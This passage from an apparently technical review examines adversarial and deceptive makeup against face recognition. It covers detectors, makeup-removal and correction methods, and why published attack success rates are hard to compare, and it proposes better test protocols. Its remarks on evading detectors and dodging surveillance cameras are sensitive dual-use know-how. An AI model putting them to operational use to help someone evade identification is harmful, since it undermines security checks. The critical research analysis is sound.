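The weights $c_i$ are positive for attacks and negative for honest attempts, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A vector surrounded by attack examples gets a high value, which the program converts to a score between 0 and 1. Rathgeb and colleagues preferred this to training a neural network because they had so few examples that a large network would probably have memorised them.

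### Synthetic attacks for training

No public collection contained enough makeup impersonations to train the detector, so the researchers generated 3,290 of them. They randomly paired bare-faced pictures from the FRGCv2 collection with 641 celebrity portraits from CelebA showing heavy makeup, a frontal pose and a closed mouth.

For each pair, a program located the landmarks on both faces and warped the bare face to align its landmarks with the celebrity's. This imitates how makeup artists make a nose look slimmer or eyes look larger. The makeup transfer system, BeautyGAN, then copied the celebrity's makeup onto the warped face. The difference between the result and the celebrity's portrait served as one training attack. For examples without an attack, the researchers used unaltered pairs of pictures of the same person from FRGCv2.

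The warping exaggerates what makeup can do, since contouring can make a nose look narrower but can't move the corner of an eye. The researchers also varied the strength of the warping, to represent artists of different skill, and used several makeup transfer programs, but neither change improved detection.

### Three missed attacks out of 428

The researchers tested the detector on the 428 comparisons between women wearing makeup and their celebrity targets in MIFS, the collection from YouTube tutorials. Some of the honest attempts also came from MIFS, but its pictures of the same person are nearly identical, so the researchers added 529 pairs with more variation from another collection, FERET. The table compares their detector with simpler ones, with all figures in percent. At the equal error rate, the percentage of attacks a detector misses equals the percentage of honest attempts it wrongly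 flags.

| What the detector examines | Equal error rate | Honest attempts flagged when it misses 5% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace embedding of the live picture only | 38.8 | 90.1 |
| Skin texture in both pictures | 33.8 | 97.9 |
| Estimated depth in both pictures | 21.9 | 51.5 |
| Landmark positions in both pictures | 16.4 | 29.8 |
| FaceNet embeddings of both pictures | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| ArcFace embeddings of both pictures | 0.7 | 0.4 |

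Most of the detection accuracy comes from the reference picture. With the live picture alone, ArcFace's embedding did only somewhat better than guessing, which would give an equal error rate of 50%.

An equal error rate of 0.7% corresponds to three missed attacks out of 428. However, the commercial recognition system in the same study accepted only 27 of the 428 attacks at an FMR of 0.1%. Rathgeb and colleagues don't report whether the three missed attacks were among those 27. If all three were, the detector missed 11% of the attacks that fooled the recognition system.

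A stricter recognition threshold might have worked nearly as well as the detector. At an FMR of 0.01%, the commercial system accepted nine of the 428 attacks and rejected fewer than 0.1% of genuine attempts. Those genuine attempts came from FRGCv2, so they may have been easier than the ones in the detector's test. Even so, MIFS is too weak a test to show that an operator needs a separate detector, because showing that requires attacks that a strict threshold would let through.

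### Everyday makeup and false alarms

Some of the honest pairs from MIFS show makeup on one or both faces, but Rathgeb and colleagues don't report a separate false alarm rate for these pairs. In *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images* (2021), Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues tested everyday makeup directly, using pictures from Drozdowski and colleagues' collection of skilled artists' work.

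Their detector also subtracts the two embeddings, but it trains only on pairs without an attack, so it needs no synthetic attacks. It learns how pictures of one person normally differ because of age, lighting and pose, then flags any pair that differs in an unusual way. Its equal error rate was 3.56% when separating everyday makeup from skilled impersonations.

The collection has only 54 impersonations, so this rate means about two missed attacks. The researchers tried twelve combinations of classifier and comparison method, and ten had the same rate, probably because there were so few pictures. They warn readers to treat the results with care.

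Still, the detector seems to improve on using the recognition threshold alone here. In the tests by Drozdowski and colleagues, ArcFace at its strictest setting rejected 7.1% of women in everyday makeup and accepted 9.8% of the impersonations. ArcFace's equal error rate must lie between those two figures, so the detector's rate is at most half that. Ibsen and colleagues used only a subset of the collection, and possibly a different ArcFace model, which could account for some of the improvement.

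Detecting deceptive makeup is difficult because honest users also wear makeup, as Rathgeb (2020) pointed out in a talk, *Impact of facial beautification on face recognition*. Everyday makeup is a hard negative, an innocent example that closely resembles what the detector should find. Kotwal and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, trained a neural network to find makeup that imitates ageing. It also did well on datasets of beauty makeup, and Rathgeb and colleagues suspect that it responds to makeup of any kind. Such a detector can look accurate in a test where no honest user wears makeup, but wrongly flag honest users who wear it in practice.

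Its errors would also fall mostly on women, who wear most makeup. If 60% of the women and 2% of the men at a gate wore visible makeup, a detector that flagged all of them would stop women at 30 times the rate of men. The burden would also vary by country and community, because makeup is a daily necessity for many women in some places and much less common in others. Rathgeb, Ibsen and their colleagues don't break down false alarms by sex or culture in any of their tests, so it is unknown how evenly their own detectors' errors fall across these groups.

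Even low error rates produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impersonator, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.7% stops about 70 honest people for each attacker. At 3.56%, it stops about 356. An operator could respond to an alarm without refusing entry, for example by asking an officer to look at the passport. Rathgeb and colleagues mention that a system that detects makeup could also change how it extracts features from the face.

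### Detecting a disguise from one picture

In 2026, Taraghi and colleagues returned to detection without a reference picture. Their program first examines the whole face and produces a heatmap of the areas that suggest a disguise. It then cuts out seven regions, including each eye, and passes each one to its own small network. The heatmap determines each region's weight in the final decision.

On their collection of disguises, many of which include latex or silicone, the equal error rate was 9.8%, compared with 15.2% for an earlier general-purpose detector. At its normal setting, the program missed 6.8% of disguises and flagged 11.1% of undisguised faces. These rates are far lower than the 38.8% for the live picture alone in the 2020 study, but the newer program was trained on real disguises, and prosthetics may be easier to detect than cosmetics. The disguised and undisguised faces also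 came from partly different sources, so the program may have learned some differences between the photographs rather than between the faces.

The researchers don't state how many of the undisguised people wore everyday makeup. This omission is more serious because of their second test, which used SiW-Mv2, a standard collection of attacks on face recognition that includes "cosmetics" as a category. The program's average error on that category was only 1.34%. A program that flags cosmetics so reliably may well also flag honest users who wear makeup.

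Heavy disguises can also interfere with the steps before recognition. Dlib, a common tool for finding facial landmarks, failed on 78 of the 853 disguised pictures but only seven of the 719 others. A newer program found the landmarks in every picture. The 2020 detector used dlib to align faces, so some disguised faces might never have reached its classifier.

### Would a detector catch computed eye shadow?

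Rathgeb, Ibsen, Taraghi and their respective colleagues did not test makeup computed to fool a model. Nobody appears to have tried the 2020 detector on designs confined to the eyes, such as those from Adv-Makeup.

There is some reason to expect a detector based on the difference between two face embeddings to work. On IRSE50, an impersonation that barely passes has a similarity of about 0.25 to the target, which corresponds to a difference vector of length 1.22. That is closer to the length for typical strangers, about 1.41, than to the 0.89 for two ordinary pictures of one person with a similarity of 0.60, so a detector trained on genuine pairs should flag it. Computing the embeddings with a different network from the recognition system's would help, because the eye shadow would then have to fool both networks, and Adv-Makeup transferred poorly between models.

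However, the synthetic training attacks change the shape and colour of the whole face, so their difference vectors may point in different directions from those produced by eye shadow. Ibsen and colleagues' detector doesn't depend on examples of attacks, but it was less accurate on mild changes. Its equal error rate was about 18% to 25% on digitally retouched portraits, compared with zero on silicone masks. The retouching was meant to beautify people without changing their identity, so this result is only weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a small area of makeup.

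Examining the live picture alone seems less promising. Taraghi and colleagues' program has a separate network for each eye, which should help it detect a local change. But Adv-Makeup trained its eye shadow to look like real eye makeup, which a usable detector must not flag.

An attacker who knows about the detector could also include its score in the attack loss. The SVM's formula is smooth, so someone with a copy could calculate how each change of colour would affect the score. Ibsen and colleagues leave attackers with such knowledge to future work. They cite FaceGuard, which detected adversarial attacks from six tools that were not used to train it with 99.81% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would recognise a painted design in a photograph.

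### Removing the makeup or correcting for it

A system can try to match the person despite the makeup instead of raising an alarm. *Anti-Makeup* (2017) describes an early method that uses a GAN to generate a bare-faced version of the picture and then compares it with the reference. *PSGAN++* (2021) compares several such methods on 2,611 pairs of pictures with and without makeup. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system correctly matched 77.4% of pairs after PSGAN++ had removed the makeup, and 55.6% after the 2017 method had. The comparison covers only removal methods, so it doesn't show whether matching would have worked better with the makeup left on.

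A generator that removes makeup also redraws the face. *AIFR* ran images through three makeup-removal programs before passing them to ArcFace. SAMC, from *Cosmetic-Aware Makeup Cleanser* (2020), does not rely on matched before-and-after pictures. The other two, DiffClean and the system in *MAD* (2025), use diffusion models. *AIFR* also retrained ArcFace on faces wearing makeup.

Their own method, AIFR, leaves both the picture and ArcFace unchanged and corrects the calculation halfway through. At that point, ArcFace represents the face as a grid of 14 by 14 positions. A small added network predicts a correction

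$$\Delta=s\,(M\odot R),$$

where $R$ is the proposed change at each position, $M$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each position, and $s$ is an overall strength for the picture, also between 0 and 1. If $s$ is 0.5, a position on the eyelid with a weight of 0.8 receives 40% of its proposed change, and one on the cheek with a weight of 0.1 receives 5%. The rest of ArcFace then turns the corrected grid into an embedding. The operator can compare it with stored embeddings without recomputing them, which retraining the whole model might require.

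The table gives the percentage of same-person comparisons that each method matched at an FMR of 0.01%. Diffusion models added the makeup, FLUX-Makeup in the first set of pictures and Stable-Makeup in the second. AIFR and the retrained ArcFace were trained on pictures from FLUX-Makeup but not from Stable-Makeup.

| Method | FLUX-Makeup | Stable-Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, unchanged | 56.8 | 40.9 |
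| ArcFace, retrained on makeup | 47.3 | 35.8 |
| MAD removal | 24.5 | 12.6 |
| DiffClean removal | 53.9 | 36.7 |
| SAMC removal | 74.8 | 43.4 |
| AIFR | 88.1 | 51.5 |

Both diffusion-based removal programs made matching worse, as did retraining. AIFR improved matching by 31 percentage points on makeup from the generator it had trained with, but by only 11 on makeup from the other. Matching stayed high, at 85.7%, on new makeup styles from the training generator, so part of what AIFR learned seems to be how that generator alters faces. Real cosmetics could differ even more from the training makeup than the other generator's did.

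Digital makeup may also be a poor substitute for real makeup. At the same nominal FMR, unchanged ArcFace failed to match 43% of the FLUX-Makeup comparisons but only 1.1% of the women in real everyday makeup in Drozdowski and colleagues' test. The pictures of each woman in that test came from a single video, which made matching easier, but the gap is so large that the generator probably changes more than the makeup.

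None of the removal and correction methods in this comparison was tested on makeup computed to deceive a model. If removal works on an impersonator, it should restore the wearer's own face and lower the similarity to the target. Makeup like AMT-GAN's hides much of its effect in subtle changes to the face, so a program could remove all the lipstick and leave the attack in place. Adversarial training would address such attacks more directly, but it failed to stop ImU.

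### Dodging in a crowd

People passing a surveillance camera haven't claimed an identity, so the system has no reference picture to give the 2020 detector. Comparing each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist wouldn't help, because a successful dodger differs from their own enrolled picture about as much as a stranger does, and almost everyone in the street is a stranger to everyone on the list. The detector would either flag nearly everyone or miss the dodger.

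A detector that needs only one picture could still run, but at Taraghi and colleagues' error rates, it would flag about 1,110 of every 10,000 undisguised people. The number could be higher, because the researchers found that blur, poor light and compression, all common in surveillance video, led to mistakes. An alarm wouldn't identify the person, so someone would have to stop and question everyone the detector flagged. The corridor test at Ben-Gurion University used everyday makeup in neutral colours, which a detector must ignore to avoid flagging ordinary wearers.

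Correcting for makeup suits this situation better, since a system can do it for every face without flagging anyone for deception. In a search among 152 people, the right person ranked first for 96.1% of faces with makeup when AIFR was used, up from 87.0%. But everyone in that test was enrolled, while a street camera would also have to reject thousands of people who are not on its list.

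## Why the reported success rates are hard to compare

A recognition rate of 1.22%, an impersonation rate of 64% and a confidence score of 0.95 all count as successes in research on adversarial makeup. These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things under different conditions. The table shows how the main studies tested their makeup. For studies that tested both edited pictures and people wearing the makeup, it describes the test on people.

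| Study | Goal | Who or what applied the makeup | Wearers | Attacked system | Access | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdowski and colleagues | Both | Makeup artists, without a model | Not stated | ArcFace, one commercial system | None needed | Share of comparisons at four FMRs | Everyday makeup |
| Yin and colleagues, Adv-Makeup | Impersonation | Printed tattoo | 20 | Face++, Microsoft | Black-box | Success rate plotted against confidence threshold | Printed hat and glasses |
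| Lin and colleagues | Both | By hand, probably a makeup artist | 1 | Classifier for eight people | White-box | Share of video frames | Probably a bare face |
| Guetta and colleagues | Dodging | Makeup artist | 20 | ArcFace | Black-box | Share of video frames | Bare face, random makeup |
| An and colleagues, ImU | Impersonation | Cosmetology students | Not stated | Classifiers for eight and about 2,600 people | Black-box for the smaller one | Confidence in the target | Bare face, printed glasses |
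| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Dodging | Three painters | 20 | Ten models | Mostly black-box | Share of same-person comparisons | Bare face, random pattern |
| Hu and colleagues, AMT-GAN | Impersonation | Software | 0 | Four standard models, two services | Black-box | Success rate at 1%, mean confidence | Unedited photographs |
| Lyu and colleagues, 3DAM-GAN | Both | Software | 0 | Four standard models, three services | Black-box | Success rate at 1% and 0.1%, mean confidence | Unedited photographs |
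| Shamshad and colleagues, CLIP2Protect | Both | Software | 0 | Four standard models, one service | Black-box | Success rate at 1%, mean confidence | Earlier methods |
| *DiffAM* | Impersonation | Software | 0 | Four standard models, three services | Black-box | Success rate at 1%, mean confidence | Earlier methods |
| Kwon and Zhang, MASQUE | Dodging | Software | 0 | Four standard models, two services | Black-box | Success rate at 1%, rank in a search | Unedited photographs |

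Only the corridor test and *Adversarial Camouflage* used hand-applied makeup on a known group of wearers and compared it with both bare faces and random designs. Both measured dodging, so impersonation with hand-applied makeup has not been tested to the same standard.

Guetta and colleagues also scored the colourfulness of the digital makeup in the computed designs and in the random designs they used as a control. The random designs averaged 2.85 and the computed ones 2.64. This suggests that the computed designs didn't work only because they were heavier, although the scores describe the edited pictures and not the makeup on skin.

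The same 20 walks in computed makeup can produce three success rates, depending on how success is counted. The system failed to recognise the wearer in 98.8% of frames. It raised no alarm for any of the 20 people, a success rate of 100%, though the published percentages suggest that the most recognised participant matched in six of 115 frames, one short of the seven needed for an alarm. Only 12 people, or 60%, completed the walk without a single matching frame.

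Researchers also treat undetected faces differently. Guetta and colleagues leave frames without a detected face out of the calculation, while Parlayıcı and colleagues count a picture as a successful dodge if the detector finds no face in it. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of face anonymisation methods, concludes that the variety of measures in use, including success rates, drops in accuracy, cosine similarities and search ranks, impedes systematic comparison. The aim can also differ. Wei and colleagues define privacy protection as matching neither the owner of the face nor anyone else, so every successful impersonation by AMT-GAN is a failure by their definition.

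### The threshold behind a success

Most tests on edited pictures use a nominal FMR of 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% that Frontex recommends for several uses and 10,000 times the rate NIST uses to report its verification tests. As with the skilled artists, a stricter setting makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so results at 1% overstate how well impersonation would work at these lower rates and understate how well dodging would. On DFW, a web collection of disguised faces, Drozdowski and colleagues report that the highest impersonation rates fell from 50% at an FMR of 1% to 20% at 0.1%.

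Readers can't convert a success rate from one setting to another without the individual similarity scores. *HYDRO* gives thresholds for CosFace and AdaFace, two models that use the same 50-layer design but different training methods and data. Their thresholds are nearly equal at a false match rate of 0.1% (0.22 and 0.20), but differ more at 0.001% (0.40 and 0.30). An impersonation that scored 0.35 on both models would pass on both at 0.1%, but only on AdaFace at 0.001%.

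The nominal rate may also be wrong. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the four standard thresholds to code that the Adv-Makeup team released in July 2021, and found that ten of the 13 methods they examined use these thresholds. No paper in the chain explains where the values came from. On 500 aligned and cropped portraits, the thresholds accepted 0.8% to 2.0% of pairs of different people, fairly close to the nominal 1%. On whole photographs, which about half of the methods use, they accepted 2.3% to 5.4%, because shared backgrounds and framing make the embeddings of different people more similar.

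A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two makeup methods themselves and rescored the pictures with thresholds suited to whole photographs. AMT-GAN's impersonation rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

Even the higher DiffAM figure is far below the 76% that its developers published and other teams roughly reproduced. DiffAM's own scoring code gave nearly the same low result on the same pictures, so the gap must arise when the program generates the pictures. The published figure is an average over five reference makeups, whereas the released code uses one by default. In a test with one target person, the most successful makeup reached 53%, but using all five raised the average only from 34% to 40%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

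Two papers report average success rates of 45% and 30% for AMT-GAN on the same dataset, with the same four models and nominal thresholds. When researchers compare their own method with someone else's, a 15-point lead may therefore reflect how they ran the other method.

### Old models

The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019. Wang and colleagues observe that research on physical attacks tends to lag behind and focus on classic models. An attack can transfer well among these models and still fail on a current one.

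Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how much success rates can vary with the face recognition model, though they used pixel noise rather than makeup. They tested the same altered photographs, properly aligned, on the four standard models and on three newer ones trained on larger collections of faces. MI-FGSM noise dodged recognition in 24% of cases on the standard models and about 2% on the newer ones. A stronger attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, succeeded 86% of the time on the standard models and between 21% and 73% of the time on the newer ones.

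Old surrogates account for part of this drop. When the researchers added one newer model to the surrogates, MI-FGSM's success rate on a different newer model rose from 6% to 23%. A poor result on a current system may therefore mean the attacker used outdated surrogates, not that the system resists the attack in general.

Makeup might lose less effectiveness than noise, because it depends less on fine detail. When software shrinks a photograph, it samples the picture at fixed positions. Moving these positions by half a pixel of the smaller picture reduced the success rate of the noise attack MI-FGSM on IR152 by 55.5 percentage points, but reduced those of the makeup attacks AMT-GAN and DiffAM by only about 2 points and 1 point. This is a reason not to apply the noise results directly to makeup, but it doesn't show that makeup would work on newer models, on which Parlayıcı and colleagues tested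 only pixel noise. The painted patterns in *Adversarial Camouflage* mostly failed against the transformer models.

### Confidence scores from commercial services

A commercial service is a more realistic opponent than a research model from 2018, but it returns a score on a scale of the company's own. Many researchers report the average of these scores over their $N$ pictures, which Wang and colleagues call the mean confidence score:

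$$\text{MCS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{confidence}(x_i^{\text{adv}})$$

An average score doesn't show how many pictures passed. Suppose a service requires a score of at least 70. One impersonation attack produces five pictures that score 95 and five that score 25, so its average is 60 and half of its pictures succeed. Another produces ten pictures that all score 65, so its average is higher even though none of its pictures succeed.

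This distinction may explain a disagreement about Adv-Makeup. Its developers tested it on Face++ and Microsoft's service and found that the tattoos did better than printed hats and glasses. *RSTAM* (2022), a paper on a rival attack that uses a small mobile printer, calls Adv-Makeup ineffective against commercial systems. Both could be true if the tattoos beat the alternatives but usually scored below the thresholds that customers use.

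Tests of Amazon's Rekognition show how much a reported success rate can depend on the similarity threshold for a match. Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted 300 pairs of different people, whose similarity scores averaged 0.94 out of 100 and never exceeded 10. Every threshold from 10 to 90 therefore gave no false matches in this sample. Over the same range, the success rate of one pixel-noise dodging attack rose from 21% to 78%, so two teams testing the same pictures could report success rates 57 points apart, both with no false matches. At 80, the threshold Amazon documents for a match, the success rate was 74%.

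Face++ publishes thresholds for particular false match rates, but those rates may not hold for the pictures researchers use. At the threshold for a 0.1% false match rate, the service matched 1.7% of 300 pairs of different people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 3.8%.

The services also change, which may be why Amazon and Face++ recognised most AMT-GAN pictures in later tests. To tell whether a service had been updated or the attack was weak, a team would have to submit the same altered and unaltered pictures on several dates. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat the Adv-Makeup test, because Microsoft announced in 2022 that customers would have to apply to use its face recognition service.

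### Twenty people and two thousand frames

In the digital part of the corridor study, computed makeup fooled ArcFace on all 20 faces. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the faces are independent, the chance of 20 successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. With a failure rate of 5%, a perfect score would still occur 36% of the time. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

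$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

If a method works on all 20 people tested, it could still fail for up to about 15% of people, or one in seven. This limit comes from a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of people tested, and it assumes that the 20 resemble the people the result is applied to. The participants in the corridor study were all between 20 and 28, so the calculation doesn't cover older faces.

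Video can make a small sample look large, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The corridor cameras recorded ten frames a second, and the published percentages imply about 100 frames per walk, or roughly 2,000 for the 20 participants. If those frames were independent, the bare-faced recognition rate of 47.57% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But the rates for individual participants have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Using people as the unit gives

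$$47.6\pm 2.09\times\frac{16.1}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 47.6\pm 7.5.$$

For estimating this average, the 2,000 frames contain about as much information as 190 independent ones, so the margin of error is more than three times as wide as it would be if all 2,000 were independent. Filming the same people for longer would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people and between their walks.

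*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* reports 3,300 physical impersonation tests using stickers, but these apparently come from ten volunteers, each photographed 110 times, and three victims, which makes only 30 combinations of attacker and victim. Parlayıcı and colleagues formed 124,750 pairs from 500 portraits to set their thresholds, but give their sample size as 500 because the pairs reuse the same faces.

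Even a small sample can show that an effect exists. If computed makeup made no difference in the corridor, the chance of recognition falling for all 20 participants would be about one in a million.

### A test that others could compare

A comparable test would start with four pictures of each wearer: a bare face, ordinary makeup of similar strength, the computed design edited into the bare-faced picture, and the same design applied to the skin. The camera and lighting would stay the same. A second bare-faced picture and a second application on another day would show how much the scores vary even with the same design. Some wearers should apply the makeup themselves, and researchers should report those results separately from results with professional application.

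These pictures would allow a direct measure of how much of a dodging effect survives on skin. With $s$ for the similarity to the wearer's enrolled photograph,

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{s_{\text{bare}}-s_{\text{painted}}}{s_{\text{bare}}-s_{\text{edited}}}.$$

Suppose the bare face has a similarity score of 0.60, the edited picture 0.15 and the painted face 0.30. The edit lowers the score by 0.45 and the paint lowers it by 0.30, so the paint keeps two-thirds of the edit's effect. The success rates, however, depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, only the edited picture escapes recognition, so the makeup seems to have no effect on skin. At 0.40, both escape, so the makeup seems to work as well on skin as in the edited picture. For impersonation, the same calculation would use the rise in similarity to the target person.

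Parlayıcı and colleagues recommend reporting differences in similarity rather than in success rates. They compared aligned pictures with whole photographs at several strengths of pixel noise. Across those strengths, the gap in success rate between the two kinds of picture varied by a factor of 8.2, while the gap in similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34. Success rates bunch together near 0% and 100%, where even a large change in similarity may alter few decisions.

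Operators still need error rates, and for these Parlayıcı and colleagues advise researchers to align the faces, set each threshold on labelled images prepared the same way, report the threshold, and give dodging and impersonation results separately. The test should cover settings of 1%, 0.1% and stricter, and include at least one recent model that was not used to compute the makeup.

Standard measures already exist for the results. Drozdowski and colleagues use two from the international standards body ISO: the share of impersonation attempts that match the target (IAPMR) and the share of concealment attempts that fail to match the wearer (CAPNMR). They also report a measure that adds the system's ordinary mistakes to its impersonation failures:

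$$\text{RIAPAR}=1+\text{IAPMR}-(1-\text{FNMR})=\text{IAPMR}+\text{FNMR}$$

FNMR is the share of ordinary same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. At the strictest setting, ArcFace accepted 9.8% of the artists' impersonations and had an FNMR of 0.5%, which add up to 10.3%. A system that rejected everyone would stop every impersonator but score 100%, so it wouldn't appear secure.

Researchers should also publish the scores for each wearer so that readers can apply a different threshold or group the results by person. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, they would need to test 59 independent wearers with no failures. If the makeup failed for one person, they would need 93.
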